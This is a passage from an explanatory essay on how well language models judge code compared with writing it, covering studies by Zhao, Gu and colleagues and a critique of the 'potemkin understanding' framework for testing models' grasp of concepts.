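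Zhao and colleagues then took the problems each model could solve and counted how many it could also judge correctly. GPT-4o correctly judged 31 of the 120 problems it solved, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 36 of 107, and GPT-3.5 judged 7 of 119.

These counts may exaggerate the difference. Solving a problem takes one correct program, but each problem has about four solutions to judge. If a problem counted only when the model judged all four correctly, a model that judged 72% of solutions correctly would succeed on about 27% of problems, which is roughly GPT-4o's result. This does not easily explain why GPT-3.5's count is as low as seven.

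More recent models are clearly better at related tasks that involve judging code. In *Delulu*, Claude 4.5 Opus accepted the original code and rejected the altered version in 92.1% of pairs, although the errors in the altered versions all involved names that don't exist. The strongest models of late 2026 can find nearly every fault in the programs of *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* without running them. Neither study had the models write solutions to the same problems, so neither shows whether the models' judgments now agree with the code they write.

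### Whether a test for people works on a model

The remark by Savelka and colleagues about the student assumes, as teachers routinely do, that a student who answers a few exam questions correctly has probably understood the subject. Students misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, and a few questions are enough to reveal most of them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reasoning may fail for a model.

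In the potemkin understanding framework, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their *f* matches *f\** on every example. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its *f* differs from *f\** on some other example.

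For example, suppose people only ever misread the function `largest` as returning the smallest, first or last number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 5, these mistakes give 3, 3 and 5, so a person who answers 9 must have understood the function. But a model that misreads it as returning the middle item would also answer 9, so the correct answer doesn't show that a model understood the function.

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues used defining a concept as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, none of which involve code. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when they did, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one.

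The reported failure rate for recognising examples was 55%, on a scale where 100% means guessing. Guessing is wrong half the time, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

The argument is sound, but its usual summary is too strong. A test that works for people will work for models if models misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do, but this condition isn't necessary. A model could make mistakes that no person would make, and the test would still be valid as long as each of those mistakes led to a wrong answer on at least one question. For example, also asking about the list 9, 3, 5 would catch the model that returns the middle item.

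It is also doubtful that a definition is a keystone for people. Most of the 1983 programmers could presumably have explained what a counter does, yet 41 of 44 gave the wrong starting value in the odd averaging program. By the same standard, they had potemkin understanding of counters, which suggests that people, too, can explain a concept and still misapply it. Some of the models' failures may also have been slips rather than signs of a mistaken interpretation, just as people who understand addition sometimes add wrongly.

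Tests of code should include the mistakes that models make, not only those that teachers expect from students, and wrong programs written by models are a ready source of them. Gu and colleagues found that models were no worse at judging their own wrong programs than those of other models, and that wrong programs from weaker models were about as hard to judge as those from stronger ones. Testers may therefore be able to use mistakes from a few cheap models to test many others.
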